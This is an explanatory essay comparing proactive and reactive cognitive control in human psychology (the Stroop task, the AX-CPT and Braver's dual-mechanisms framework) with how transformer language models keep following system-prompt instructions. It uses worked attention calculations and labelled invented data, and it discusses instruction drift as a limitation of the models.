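# Proactive and reactive cognitive control, and which of them instruction following in language models resembles

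## Goals, habits and how a language model reads its instructions

Cognitive control is the use of a current goal to steer thought and action despite habit and distraction. For example, a driver uses it to turn off the usual road home and stop at the shop. In *The variable nature of cognitive control* (2012), the psychologist Todd Braver describes these goals as "internally maintained", and much of the research on cognitive control concerns how people maintain them. A person can hold a goal in mind before it is needed (proactive control) or recall it when some event calls for it (reactive control).

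Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, also have to act on something from earlier. A company writes an instruction at the start of a conversation and expects the model to follow it thousands of words later, often after text that makes a different response more likely. Deciding whether this resembles proactive or reactive control requires understanding the simplest laboratory case of control in people and how a model produces text.

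### The Stroop task

Most adults find it surprisingly hard to say "blue" when asked to name the ink color of the word "red" printed in blue. The American psychologist J. Ridley Stroop measured this difficulty in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (1935).

Stroop first had 70 undergraduates read colour names aloud from sheets of 100, some printed in black and some in inks that clashed with the words. They took an average of 2.3 seconds longer per sheet when the ink clashed, a difference too small to be reliable. He then had 100 students name the ink and ignore the word. They took 63.3 seconds to name the colours of 100 plain squares and 110.3 seconds, or 74 percent longer, to name the ink colours of 100 clashing words.

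The goal here is the experimenter's instruction to name the ink. The habit is reading, which literate adults have practised for years and do without trying. The two compete because the printed word prompts a response that doesn't serve the goal, and this competition is called interference. Stroop's two experiments used the same clashing sheets, so the clash alone cannot explain the delay. It slows people only when the goal favours the less practised response. Psychologists now call an item incongruent when word and ink disagree, and congruent when they agree ("red" in red ink). A person who has forgotten the goal and reads the word still gets a congruent item right, so a correct answer on one is poor evidence that the person was following the goal.

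*Not All Stroop-Type Tasks Are Alike*, a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, lists expectancy and priming alongside habit as sources of interference. In priming, something a person has just seen or done makes a response more available. A long conversation contains plenty of recent material that can have the same effect on a language model.

LibreTexts' *Top-down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing* describes a well-known computer model of the Stroop task. The model has one pathway for reading words and another for naming colours, and the reading pathway is stronger because it was trained more. The two pathways compete, and the goal adds support to the colour pathway so that it can win despite being weaker. Nothing in the model suppresses reading directly, so when the support fades, reading takes over again, even though the ability to name colours is intact.

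Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen give an everyday example of the same idea in *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function* (2001). A visitor to England who is about to cross a street has a habit of looking left, which is safe in most of the world but dangerous there. The surroundings remind the visitor that this is England, so the visitor looks right. With that knowledge still in mind, the visitor may cross several more streets safely. If the visitor forgets, the old habit returns and the visitor looks left. Miller and Cohen use the example to explain what the front part of the brain contributes, but it also shows both ways of having a goal at the right time, since a reminder brings the goal back at the first street and the visitor keeps it in mind for the next few.

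A similar slip occurs in the laboratory. *Facilitating Goal-Oriented Behaviour in the Stroop Task* discusses a proposal by the psychologists Kane and Engle that part of Stroop interference comes from "goal neglect", a failure to keep the colour-naming goal fully engaged. On that account, a slow or wrong answer can occur either because the goal is active but meets strong competition, or because it is too weakly active to compete. It is not possible to tell which happened from a single wrong answer.

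### How a model produces one token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. *Cartridges* (2025) describes how the model first processes the whole prompt and then generates one token at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, samples one and appends it to the text.

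Most current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer is a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a vector of numbers that at first represents the token alone and takes in more of the context with each layer. A hidden state had 512 numbers in the original model and has 8,192 in LLaMA2-chat-70B, a chatbot from 2023.

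Context enters through attention, the operation by which a model, at each token, takes a weighted mix of information stored at earlier tokens. The model multiplies a token's hidden state by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query stands for what the current token's computation is looking for, the key for what a token can be found by, and the value for what it contributes once found. (These glosses are only a help to intuition. Training sets the matrices, and nobody assigns the vectors a meaning.) The formula is

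$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values as rows and $d_k$ is the length of a key. For a single new token, $Q$ has just one row. The model takes the dot product of that query with every key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to keep the scores from growing too big. The softmax then raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. These are the attention weights. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

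Suppose the text so far is "French only Hello", a two-token instruction followed by a greeting, and the model is processing "Hello". Each key has four numbers, so $\sqrt{d_k}=2$, and the query for "Hello" is (2, 1, 0, 1). These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Score (halved) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
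| only | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
| Hello | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (10, 10) |

The weights are $e^2$, $e^1$ and $e^0$ (7.39, 2.72 and 1), each divided by their sum, 11.11. The output is 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 10) + 0.09 × (10, 10), or about (7.6, 3.3). The token "French" has two thirds of the weight in the output for "Hello" at this step.

That share can fall if either the text or the query changes. Adding one more token before "Hello", with a key that also scores 2, lowers the weight on "French" from 0.67 to 0.40. The key and value of "French" stay the same, but the weights must sum to one, so the new token's weight reduces the others. With the original three tokens and the query changed to (0, 2, 0, 2), "only" scores 2, the other two score 0, and the weight on "French" is about 0.11. So how much an instruction contributes depends on the rest of the text and the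 query at the current token, as well as on the instruction itself.

A real model repeats this operation many times. Each layer has several attention heads (eight in the original transformer), which run the operation in parallel with different matrices. The model adds their combined output to the token's hidden state, runs that through a feed-forward network that processes each token separately, and passes the result to the next layer. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's hidden state into the probabilities it samples from.

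In this kind of attention, the model masks out every later position, so a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The model therefore computes the keys and values for an instruction at the start of a conversation without any influence from the questions that follow.

### What is left when the token is out

After the model produces a token, only the text, now one token longer, and the key-value cache remain. The cache holds the keys and values of every token the model has processed, for every layer and head, and attention reads them when the model computes a new token. *Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs* (2025) puts the cache at about 1 GiB for 2,048 tokens in Llama 2 7B, a small model by present standards. That works out to about 262,000 stored numbers per token, while the text needs only one integer per token.

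The rest can be discarded. *CryptoGen* (2026) notes that earlier queries play no part in the current step, so the model doesn't need to keep them. It also doesn't need to keep the attention weights or the token probabilities, including those of tokens that were nearly chosen. The hidden states can be discarded once the model has computed keys and values from them.

Nor does the cache fade. Earlier tokens' vectors are frozen, as *Curved Inference* (2025) puts it: the model does not revise them as the conversation goes on. As long as the whole conversation stays in the cache, the keys and values of an instruction are exactly the same after 5,000 tokens as after 50. Human memory offers nothing so exact. (Some systems do discard parts of the cache to save space, and then this no longer holds.)

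The cache at least saves time, whether or not it counts as a memory separate from the text. If someone deleted it, the model could rebuild it by processing the same text again. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) argues for a related claim, that the cache contains no information beyond the hidden states from which the model computes it. Even so, the cache can hold the results of work that the model did at earlier tokens, and later tokens can use those results.

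### Instructions, and what it means to drift from them

Developers usually put their instructions in a system prompt, which is text at the start of a model's context that sets how it should behave throughout. The user's messages and the model's replies follow in the same sequence of tokens. The model processes the system prompt like the rest of that sequence, as tokens with keys and values, although it may have learned in training to give the system prompt more weight.

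A standing instruction applies to every reply. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses "Always reply in French" as a system prompt and gives "Always respond with a haiku" as another example. A triggered instruction applies only when a stated event occurs, as in "If the customer mentions a refund, give the number of the complaints desk." When the customer does so, the word "refund" appears in the text and may help to reactivate the instruction. "Always reply in French" has no triggering event, and it applies to the fortieth reply as much as to the first, even if nothing in the fortieth message relates to French.

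The Stroop terms apply fairly well to language models. Li and colleagues tested the French instruction with a question in English, "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and used a language detector to score how French the answer was. The goal is to answer in French, and the nearest thing to a habit is the tendency, learned in training, to answer in the language of the question. English text earlier in the conversation adds interference from recent priming. A question in French would be the congruent case, and a French answer to it would be little evidence that the instruction had an effect.

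Instruction drift occurs when a model follows an instruction less and less, even though the instruction is still in the context and nobody has withdrawn it. For example, a travel assistant has the system prompt "Always reply in French", and a customer writes to it in English. The first several replies are in French. Then the customer pastes in a long hotel description in English and asks about breakfast, and the assistant opens with "Bien sûr" but continues in English. Two messages later, the whole reply is in English. This would not count as drift if the customer had asked for English, or if the conversation had grown so long that the system prompt fell out of the context. Li and colleagues reported drift within eight rounds of conversation in LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since replaced.

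If the whole conversation is still in the cache, the keys and values for the travel assistant's instruction, "Always reply in French", are all there unaltered, unlike a phone number that a person has forgotten. Their effect on the next token has weakened, however. The mechanics leave open whether the model holds an instruction in force throughout a conversation or recovers it each time it produces a token. At every token the model computes a new query and can draw on the instruction's keys and values again, which looks like recovering the goal each time. But attention also writes information from earlier tokens into the hidden states of later ones, and *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) points out that this information may persist there even after the original token has gone from the cache. After six turns in French, the next reply may be in French more because of those turns than because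 of the system prompt, which looks more like maintaining a goal from one moment to the next.

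## Proactive and reactive control defined

"Maintained" and "recovered" are too vague to settle a case like the French replies. Psychologists usually take their definitions from the dual-mechanisms framework, which holds that people have both modes of control and shift between them depending on the task, the person and the condition of the brain. *Explaining the Many Varieties of Working Memory Variation* (Braver, Gray and Burgess, 2007) set out the framework and distinguished the modes by their information processing, computational properties, timing and brain systems. Braver's 2012 review emphasizes timing most.

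### How the modes differ

In proactive control, a person activates the goal before a demanding event and keeps it active, so that attention, perception and action already favour the goal when the event comes. In reactive control, the goal is inactive until the event itself brings it back, and the person deals with interference that has already begun. Braver describes proactive control as "early selection" and reactive control as "late correction".

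In a Stroop task with a blank screen between words, a person has to name the color of each word's ink. Under proactive control, she keeps that goal active during the blank and experiences less conflict when "red" appears in blue. Under reactive control, she lets the goal lapse during the blank. The conflict between "red" and blue then brings it back, and she answers correctly but later. If the word is instead "green" in green ink, there is no conflict and the goal may not come back.

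Proactive control needs an advance cue that is strong and reliable enough to be worth acting on. Reactive control can work without an advance cue, but it needs a trigger at the moment of use, either interference or something the person's memory associates with the goal. The goal stays inactive if the trigger is faint or hard to tell from other things, and it can also stay inactive if a distraction comes at the wrong moment.

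Proactive control requires holding a goal in working memory, the small amount of information that a person can keep ready for immediate use, which leaves less room for everything else. It also commits the person to an expectation, making them less sensitive to things they haven't prepared for. If the cue was misleading, the preparation does harm, and a letter task called the AX-CPT makes use of this effect. Reactive control leaves the interval free for other work, but the response is slower and the person has to find the goal again each time.

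Braver uses these trade-offs to explain why a brain would have two modes when one would be simpler. This explanation is a reason to expect both modes, but not evidence that both exist. He makes no claim about whether goals take the form of words or whether people are aware of them, so we can apply the definitions to a system without first deciding whether it is conscious.

### The shopping trip

Braver's everyday example is a person who means to buy groceries on the way home from work. Suppose she decides this in the morning. Keeping it in mind all day would be impractical, so she stores the intention and thinks about other things. In the afternoon a colleague suggests a late meeting and she agrees, because the shopping doesn't come to mind. When she gets into the car, she sees the shopping list she left on the seat and remembers the goal. Without the list, she would probably drive straight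 home.

Now suppose she decides shortly before leaving work. The wait is short enough for her to keep the goal in mind throughout, so she turns down the late meeting and takes the road to the shop without needing a reminder.

She may get her groceries in both cases, so arriving at the shop is poor evidence of which mode she used. The meeting is better evidence, because an active goal affects choices made before the goal is needed. Taking the list off the seat would also help show which mode she used, since it would probably ruin her morning plan and leave her afternoon one unaffected.

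Reactive control that relies on detecting conflict can work only if the situation itself prompts the competing response. A clashing Stroop word prompts both responses at once. On the drive home, nothing competes with the usual road until something reminds her of the shop, so detecting interference would not have helped her carry out the morning plan. An English question to the travel assistant is more like the drive, because little in it prompts an answer in French.

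### The proposed brain basis

Braver gives lateral prefrontal cortex, the outer side of the front of the brain, a central part in both modes. In proactive control, it becomes active before the demanding event and stays active through the wait, whereas in reactive control its activity rises briefly after the event.

To hold a goal, the brain has to let the right information into prefrontal cortex and then keep it there. Braver proposes that a short burst of dopamine, at the moment the cue appears, acts as a gate: it lets the cue's information in and allows prefrontal activity to continue after the cue has gone. If there is no burst, the cue produces only a passing response. Braver, Kizhner and colleagues, in *The Dual Mechanisms of Cognitive Control Project* (2021), add a steadier dopamine signal that helps to maintain the goal afterwards. (Whether maintenance requires neurons to fire continuously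 is a separate question.)

In reactive control, other brain regions send the signal to reactivate the goal. One is the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, which detects competition between responses. If an associated cue brings the goal back, as the shopping list did, the signal comes instead from regions involved in memory, in the parietal and medial temporal lobes.

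The anterior cingulate may also have a part in proactive control. Burgess and Braver (2010), in *Neural Mechanisms of Interference Control in Working Memory*, describe it as tracking conflict over two timescales. A single conflict prompts an immediate correction, while repeated conflicts prompt preparation for more.

Imaging studies partly support this picture. *Brain Mechanisms of Proactive and Reactive Cognitive Control* (2025), a meta-analysis Vina Goghari presented at an Association for Psychological Science convention, linked lateral prefrontal cortex to both modes, as the framework predicts. It also linked proactive control to regions outside lateral prefrontal cortex, which was presented as evidence against the theory. But Braver's main prediction is about when prefrontal cortex is active, and a map of where activity occurs can't test that.

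### What happens when people expect interference

Burgess and Braver did test the timing. They reasoned that preparing for interference is worth the effort only if interference is likely, so people who expect a lot of it should use more proactive control.

Nineteen people did a memory task in a brain scanner. On each trial they saw five words for 2.5 seconds, waited 5 seconds, and then saw one more word, the probe. They pressed one button if the probe was among the five and another if not. Interference came from probes that were absent from the current five but had appeared in the previous set. These words are familiar, so people are inclined to answer "yes" when the answer is "no". Participants took an average of 1,109 milliseconds to reject these familiar words and 890 to reject new ones, and they made more errors on the familiar words.

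The experimenters then varied how often familiarity was misleading. In every block of trials, half of the probes came from the previous set. The right answer to these familiar probes was "no" 20 percent of the time in some blocks and 80 percent of the time in others. Participants could not know before the probe appeared whether a trial would bring interference. Any higher activity during the wait in the 80 percent blocks therefore had to be a general effect of those blocks, not a response to the probe.

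Eleven regions, several of them in lateral prefrontal cortex, were more active during the delay before the probe when people expected interference than when they expected little, averaging 0.90 percent above the resting baseline compared with 0.55 percent. None of the regions that Burgess and Braver searched had the opposite pattern. At the probe, six regions responded more to misleading familiar words than to new words when interference was rare, but only one did when it was common. The framework predicts this shift in activity from the probe to the delay before it.

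The evidence for the delay is better than the evidence for the probe. Burgess and Braver chose the eleven regions because they were more active in the high-interference blocks, so the size of the difference is probably an overestimate, but it is reassuring that no region showed the opposite pattern. At the probe, the contrast was between six regions and one, but when they directly compared the response to misleading words between the two kinds of block in those same regions, they found no significant difference. This can happen because a region can pass a threshold in one condition and miss it in the other without having changed much.

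The change in expectation also had no significant effect on speed or accuracy in the scanner. In an earlier pilot with 41 people, misleading familiarity slowed "no" answers by 187 milliseconds when it was rare and 145 when it was common. That difference was not significant either, although a broader test that included "yes" answers found a significant effect. Perhaps the modes work about equally well against interference in this task. Or some of the extra activity during the wait may have come from something other than holding a goal, such as studying the five words harder. Burgess and Braver acknowledge that their measure could include such activity.

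Recordings of the brain's electrical activity, which are much more precise in time, give some support to the reactive half. In *The dynamics of proactive and reactive cognitive control processes* (2013), people did a version of the Stroop task in which they identified the word and ignored its colour. The word and colour clashed on half of the trials for one group and on a fifth for another. A late brain response to clashing words was larger in the group that rarely saw them. The paper suggests that this response reflects a readjustment that people need more when they have prepared less, as would be expected of reactive control. However, surprise at a rare event might also produce a larger response.

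### Inhibition and memory

Proactive control prevents interference, but it need not do so by inhibition, the suppression of a response. Whether control is proactive or reactive depends on when the goal acts, not on what it does. For example, the computer model of the Stroop task in which the goal supports the colour pathway and suppresses nothing could work in either mode, depending on whether the support arrives before or after the word.

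Inhibition can also occur in either mode. In a stopping task, a person presses a button at each "go" signal but has to hold back if a stop signal follows. Reactive inhibition is cancelling the press after the stop signal appears. Proactive inhibition is preparing to stop beforehand, for instance by responding more cautiously when stop signals are likely. These terms are confusing enough that van den Wildenberg, Ridderinkhof and Wylie wrote a review to clarify them, *Towards Conceptual Clarification of Proactive Inhibitory Control*. Memory researchers also use "proactive interference" for the trouble that old information causes with new, as in Burgess and Braver's task. Despite its name, this interference has no particular connection to proactive control, and people can deal with it in either mode.

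Proactive control uses working memory to hold a goal, and reactive control often relies on a reminder to retrieve a goal from long-term memory. Equating the two kinds of control with the two kinds of memory would still be a mistake, because a person can retrieve a goal early and then hold it. If the shopper happens to remember the groceries in the middle of the afternoon and keeps them in mind from then on, she is using proactive control even though the goal came from long-term memory.

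Braver also describes an experiment in which people had to remember a set of items during a delay, until a probe appeared. When they expected only a few items, brain activity rose during the delay, as if they were keeping the items ready for the probe. When they expected more than they could hold, activity fell during the delay and rose at the probe, as if they were using the probe to search their memory. The difference remained on trials where the actual number of items was the same, so the mode depended on what people expected rather than on the number of items or the kind of memory task.

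### Two mechanisms or one scale

The framework's name implies two mechanisms, but people may instead have a single process for supporting the current goal, which they switch on earlier or later. Braver suggests that the modes are "at least semi-independent", but in the same review he says that nobody had directly confirmed their independence.

Later papers tend to treat proactive and reactive control as separate mechanisms with more confidence. Tang et al. (2022) write that researchers have separated the mechanisms by their timing, computation and brain basis. Ball et al. (2023), in *Dissociating proactive and reactive control in older adults*, report that proactive control declines with age while reactive control stays intact. This could be because there are two mechanisms, or because ageing makes a single process harder to sustain than to restart.

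It is hard to test whether proactive and reactive control share mechanisms, because each mode affects the need for the other. Braver and colleagues point out that people who prepare less have more left to correct, so reactive control goes up when proactive control goes down. This would happen whether or not the two modes shared any mechanisms.

The Stroop task can be used to encourage each mode separately. If most items in a list clash, people have a reason to keep the goal active throughout, and performance should improve on every item. If half the list clashes but certain items clash much more often than others, people can't predict whether the next item will clash. They can only learn which items usually clash and respond when they see one, so the improvement should be largely limited to those items.

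One experiment compared the two arrangements in the same 89 people, who named drawings of animals with animal names printed across them. In the list-wide version, clashes slowed people by 115 milliseconds when they were rare in the list and by 86 when they were common. Both figures are for drawings that clashed half the time in either list, so only the rest of the list differed. In the item-specific version, clashes slowed people by 88 milliseconds on drawings that seldom clashed and by 64 on drawings that usually did. The reductions, 29 and 24 milliseconds, were about the same.

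The two versions had different drawbacks. When clashes were common across the whole list, people became 17 milliseconds slower on drawings whose printed name was correct, presumably because they were using the names less. This did not happen in the item-specific version, but the benefit there carried over less well to other drawings. In that version, clashes slowed people by 36 milliseconds more on drawings that clashed half the time than on drawings that usually clashed. In the list-wide version, the difference was 22 milliseconds.

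This is good evidence that people can control interference in both ways and that each way has its own pattern of effects. It is weaker evidence for two mechanisms, because a single process that supports the goal could produce both patterns, depending on when it is active and what triggers it. It would slow people on easy items if they kept it on for the whole list, and would mostly affect particular drawings if those drawings triggered it.

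The experimenters also found that people who benefited more in one version tended to benefit slightly less in the other (a correlation of −0.26). They argued that a single mechanism would produce a positive correlation. This seems right if people differ in how strong the mechanism is. But if they differ in how early they tend to use it, those who use it early will use it less later on, and the correlation could well be negative. A more decisive test, suggested by Braver, would be to find something that increases reactive control without reducing proactive control.

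Brain imaging results are mixed on whether the same regions switch between proactive and reactive control. Burgess and Braver found no region of lateral prefrontal cortex that acted proactively in one condition and reactively in the other, although an area nearer the midline did. An earlier study, which used training and incentives to change people's strategy, had found four lateral regions that switched. Burgess and Braver say that their own result could reflect a real separation or too little data.

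It is clearer that people don't have to stay in one mode. *Titrating Cognitive Control*, a doctoral dissertation by Wiemers, reports that people adjusted how much they used each mode from one trial to the next, and did so again when she repeated the experiment online. Two mechanisms working together could produce this, and so could a single process that starts earlier or later. Either way, the useful question about any system is how much it relies on each mode for a given goal.

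### A checklist

Since the definitions depend on timing and triggers, they can be applied without settling how many mechanisms there are.

| Question | Proactive control | Reactive control |
|---|---|---|
| When is the goal active? | Before the demanding event and until it comes | Only after the event has begun |
| What activates it? | A cue or decision in advance | Interference, or a cue associated with the goal |
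| How does it deal with interference? | Reduces it before it arises | Resolves it once it has arisen |
| Which events does it affect? | All of them, including easy ones | Mainly those that trigger it |
| What does it cost? | Capacity during the wait, and worse performance when the expectation is wrong | A slower response, and repeated recovery of the goal |
| When does it fail? | The advance cue is unreliable, or the goal lapses during the wait | The trigger is missing or weak, or a distraction gets in first |

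The most important rows in the table are when the goal is active and what activates it, because these determine whether a system is proactive or reactive. The drawbacks of each mode are useful evidence in people, whose capacity is small, but a system with capacity to spare could hold a goal without any drawback and still be proactive. The table omits prefrontal cortex and dopamine because they are part of how brains achieve control, and including them would rule out every machine by definition.

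A goal is "active" only if it is already affecting what the system does or how it processes what comes next. The shopping list stays on the car seat all day, complete and unchanged, but it doesn't affect whether the shopper accepts the late meeting. The stored keys and values of a system prompt also stay unchanged throughout a conversation, but this alone does not amount to proactive control.

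## How the balance is measured in people

People can answer correctly in the Stroop task whether they prepared for the conflict between word and color or dealt with it once it appeared. Most researchers use the AX-CPT to tell these apart, because preparing helps on some of its trials and hurts on others. In this task, people watch pairs of letters for one particular pair.

### One trial of the AX-CPT

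Each trial has a cue and, after a delay, a probe. The person presses one button (the target response) if the cue was A and the probe is X, and another button for any other pair. In one experiment in *Inducing Proactive Control Shifts in the AX-CPT* (Gonthier, Macnamara and colleagues, 2016), the cue stayed on the screen for one second, the screen went blank for four seconds, and the probe appeared for half a second.

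Psychologists write "B" for any cue other than A and "Y" for any probe other than X, which gives four types of trial.

| Trial | Correct response | Share in the original version | Share in a later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AX | Target | 70% | 40% |
| AY | Non-target | 10% | 10% |
| BX | Non-target | 10% | 10% |
| BY | Non-target | 10% | 40% |

In the original version, an X follows 87.5 percent of A cues, so people have good reason to prepare the target response when they see an A. They are also tempted to give that response to any X, whatever the cue was, because it is correct for 87.5 percent of Xs. In the later version, both figures are 80 percent, and A and B cues are equally common so that B cues don't stand out just because they are rare.

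Suppose the cue is A and the probe is T, which makes this an AY trial. A person using proactive control has spent the blank interval preparing to press the target button and now has to stop herself, so she is slow or gets it wrong. A person using reactive control has prepared nothing, and because a T never calls for the target response, he can answer correctly without remembering the cue.

In a BX trial, such as a G cue followed by an X probe, a person using proactive control is already prepared to press the non-target button, so the X has little effect on their response. A person using reactive control sees the X, starts to press the target button and has to recall that the cue was a G. This slows their response, and they press the wrong button if they don't recall the cue in time. BY trials are easy in both modes.

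### Turning the answers into scores

The proactive index compares the two difficult trial types:

$$\text{proactive index}=\frac{AY-BX}{AY+BX}$$

AY and BX can be either error rates or average response times. The index is positive when people make more errors or respond more slowly on AY trials than on BX trials, as expected under proactive control, and negative when the reverse is true.

Another score, d′-context, measures how well the person used the cue to tell one X from another:

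$$d'\text{-context}=z(\text{AX hits})-z(\text{BX false alarms})$$

A hit is a target response on an AX trial, and a false alarm here is a target response on a BX trial. The function $z$ turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Since $z$ is infinite for proportions of 0 and 1, Gonthier and colleagues added 0.5 to the number of errors and 1 to the number of trials before dividing errors by trials.

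The two participants below are invented, as are all their answers. Each did 200 trials of the later version.

| Invented data | Proactive participant | Reactive participant |
|---|---|---|
| AX errors | 4 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| AY errors | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| BX errors | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| AY and BX response times | 500 and 380 ms | 480 and 520 ms |
| Proactive index, errors | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Proactive index, times | 0.14 | −0.04 |
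| d′-context | 3.06 | 2.23 |

For the proactive participant, the corrected error rates are 5.5/21 = 0.262 on AY trials and 1.5/21 = 0.071 on BX trials. Her index is (0.262 − 0.071)/(0.262 + 0.071), or 0.57. Her corrected hit rate is 0.944, so d′-context is $z(0.944)-z(0.071)$ = 1.59 + 1.47 = 3.06. The reactive participant has the same hit rate but a false-alarm rate of 0.262, which gives a d′-context of 1.59 + 0.64 = 2.23.

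The two scores measure different things. Because d′-context leaves out AY trials, someone who always recalled the cue at the probe would score as well as someone who had held the cue in mind throughout. The score is evidence that the cue affected the answer, but not of when it did so. A third score, A-cue bias, includes AY trials. It is half the sum of $z$(AX hits) and $z$(AY false alarms), and it rises when people tend to give the target response after an A, whatever comes next.

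### Shifting people from one mode to the other

If the scores reflect the mode of control, telling people to prepare should raise the index, and making preparation less useful should lower it. Gonthier and colleagues tried both in three experiments with students.

To encourage preparation, the researchers told participants that an X usually follows an A, asked them to prepare the likely response during the blank, and had them practise. To discourage it, they added "no-go" trials, in which the probe was a digit and participants were meant to press nothing. A digit could follow any cue, so participants could no longer tell from the cue which response to prepare.

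| Participants | Version | AY errors | BX errors | Index, errors | d′-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | Ordinary | 13.6% | 4.5% | 0.38 | 3.34 |
| | After training | 20.8% | 4.4% | 0.50 | 3.39 |
| 92 | Ordinary | 10.0% | 5.8% | 0.11 | 3.13 |
| | With no-go trials | 7.8% | 20.1% | −0.28 | 2.46 |
| 33 | With no-go trials | 8.1% | 20.3% | −0.29 | 2.44 |
| | No-go trials, after training | 27.8% | 13.3% | 0.22 | 2.73 |

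(The index is an average of individual scores, so it differs from what the formula gives for the average error rates.)

The index moved as predicted every time. In the first experiment, though, training increased AY errors without reducing BX errors. Gonthier and colleagues suggest that BX errors had little room to fall, since young adults already use mostly proactive control and about half of these participants had made no BX errors before training. Their third experiment supports this. After no-go trials had raised BX errors to 20 percent, training lowered them to 13 percent.

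Training also made people mistakenly press a button more often when they saw a digit. Errors on these no-go trials rose from 10 to 25 percent after an A and from 18 to 37 percent after other cues, as we would expect if people were preparing a press during the blank. Training always came in the later session, so practice could explain some of the change, but in the first experiment Gonthier and colleagues found no drift towards proactive control before training began.

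The effect of the no-go trials is harder to interpret. They make it less useful to prepare a button press, but a person could still keep "the cue was a G" in mind without preparing one. The rise in BX errors suggests that people also used the cue less, but this could be because they held it in mind less firmly or because they recalled it less reliably at the probe. The index cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Gonthier and colleagues warn that if the two modes are partly independent, it would confuse a change in one with a change in the other.

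*The Dual Mechanisms of Cognitive Control (DMCC) project* (Tang, Bugg and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the task meant to increase only reactive control. On AY, BX and no-go trials, the probe appears in a different place with a different coloured border. People aren't told what this means, but they can learn that it signals a difficult trial on which they need to recall the cue. Since the signal comes only with the probe, it gives them no reason to prepare earlier. Tang and colleagues predicted fewer BX errors but slower BX responses, because recalling the cue takes time.

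Snijder, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks*, report average scores for this version. BX trials slowed people by 125 milliseconds, compared with 75 in the baseline version and 51 after training in preparation. A-cue bias was 0.06, close to the baseline of 0.09 and far below the 0.37 after training. So people seem to have relied more on recall without preparing less, which would support at least some independence between the modes. However, an unexpected border might also slow people by making them cautious. The error index changed little, from −0.18 to −0.09, which if anything looks like a small move towards proactive control.

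### Separate decisions at the cue and the probe

Lieder and Iwama (2021), in *Toward a formal theory of proactivity*, treat the two modes as the results of two decisions. When the cue appears, the person decides whether to set an intention about how to respond. When the probe appears, she decides whether to recall the cue and the rule. She can do both, in which case the recalled rule determines the answer, or neither, in which case she answers from habit. Each decision depends on whether the expected benefit exceeds the cost of the effort:

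$$P(\text{set an intention})=\frac{e^{\,\text{benefit}-\text{cost}}}{1+e^{\,\text{benefit}-\text{cost}}}$$

The probability is one half when benefit and cost are equal. The decision to recall has the same form.

With the original trial frequencies and no extra memory load, the model gives these chances of a correct answer:

| Trial | From an intention | From habit | From recalling the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
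| AX | 7/8 | 7/8 | 1 |
| AY | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| BX | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| BY | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After an A, people predict an X seven times out of eight, so the response they intend to give is usually wrong when a Y appears. Habit produces the target response to seven out of eight Xs, which is usually an error on BX trials.

Let $p$ be the chance that a person sets an intention and $r$ the chance that she recalls the rule. Leaving aside slips of the finger, her error rates are

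$$AY=\tfrac{7}{8}(1-r)\,p \qquad\text{and}\qquad BX=\tfrac{7}{8}(1-r)(1-p)$$

Putting these into the formula for the proactive index reduces it to $2p-1$. So if the model is right and $p$ and $r$ are the same on every trial, the error index measures how often a person prepares, not how often she recalls the rule. Recall affects the total number of errors instead. A BX error occurs only when a person both fails to prepare and fails to recall the rule, so it reflects a failure of reactive control rather than its use. Someone whose reactive control never failed would make no BX errors, although she might be slow.

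Lieder and Iwama fitted these two probabilities to the answers of individual participants in another AX-CPT experiment. On average, people set an intention on 58 percent of trials and recalled the rule 93 percent of the time. Across participants, estimates of $p$ ranged from almost 0 to 100 percent, and those of $r$ from 54 to 100 percent. With the average values, the formulas above give error rates of only 3.6 percent on AY trials and 2.6 percent on BX trials.

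When estimated separately for each cue, the rate of intention setting was 20 percent after an A and 80 percent after a B. This makes sense, because only a B determines the answer. But if recall is equally likely at either probe, a person with these rates would have an index of zero, the same as someone who prepares on a random half of all trials.

Lieder and Iwama also compared their model with three others, using the data from Gonthier and colleagues' 92 students. Two of the others added a step in which people suppress an intention they have set, and Lieder and Iwama's model did better than both for every participant. The third let people use only one mode on each trial. Lieder and Iwama's model did better than this one for 68 participants and worse for 24, but for 58 of the 68 the advantage was weak by the standard the comparison used. The data are therefore poor evidence that people use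 both modes on the same trial.

### Control as the gathering of evidence

In Lieder and Iwama's model, a person either has an intention or doesn't. Shvartsman, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) allow for degrees in *A Normative Theory of Decision Making From Multiple Stimuli*. They start from the diffusion decision model, a standard account of quick choices between two options. A person takes in a series of noisy samples $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ and keeps a running total of how strongly they favour one hypothesis over the other:

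$$Z_t=Z_{t-1}+\log\frac{p(y_t\mid H_1)}{p(y_t\mid H_0)}$$

The participant answers when the total evidence reaches an upper or lower threshold. In the contextual version of the model, she gathers evidence about both the cue and the probe and works out how likely each combination is. If the cue has gone by the time the probe appears, she has to draw the evidence about it from memory.

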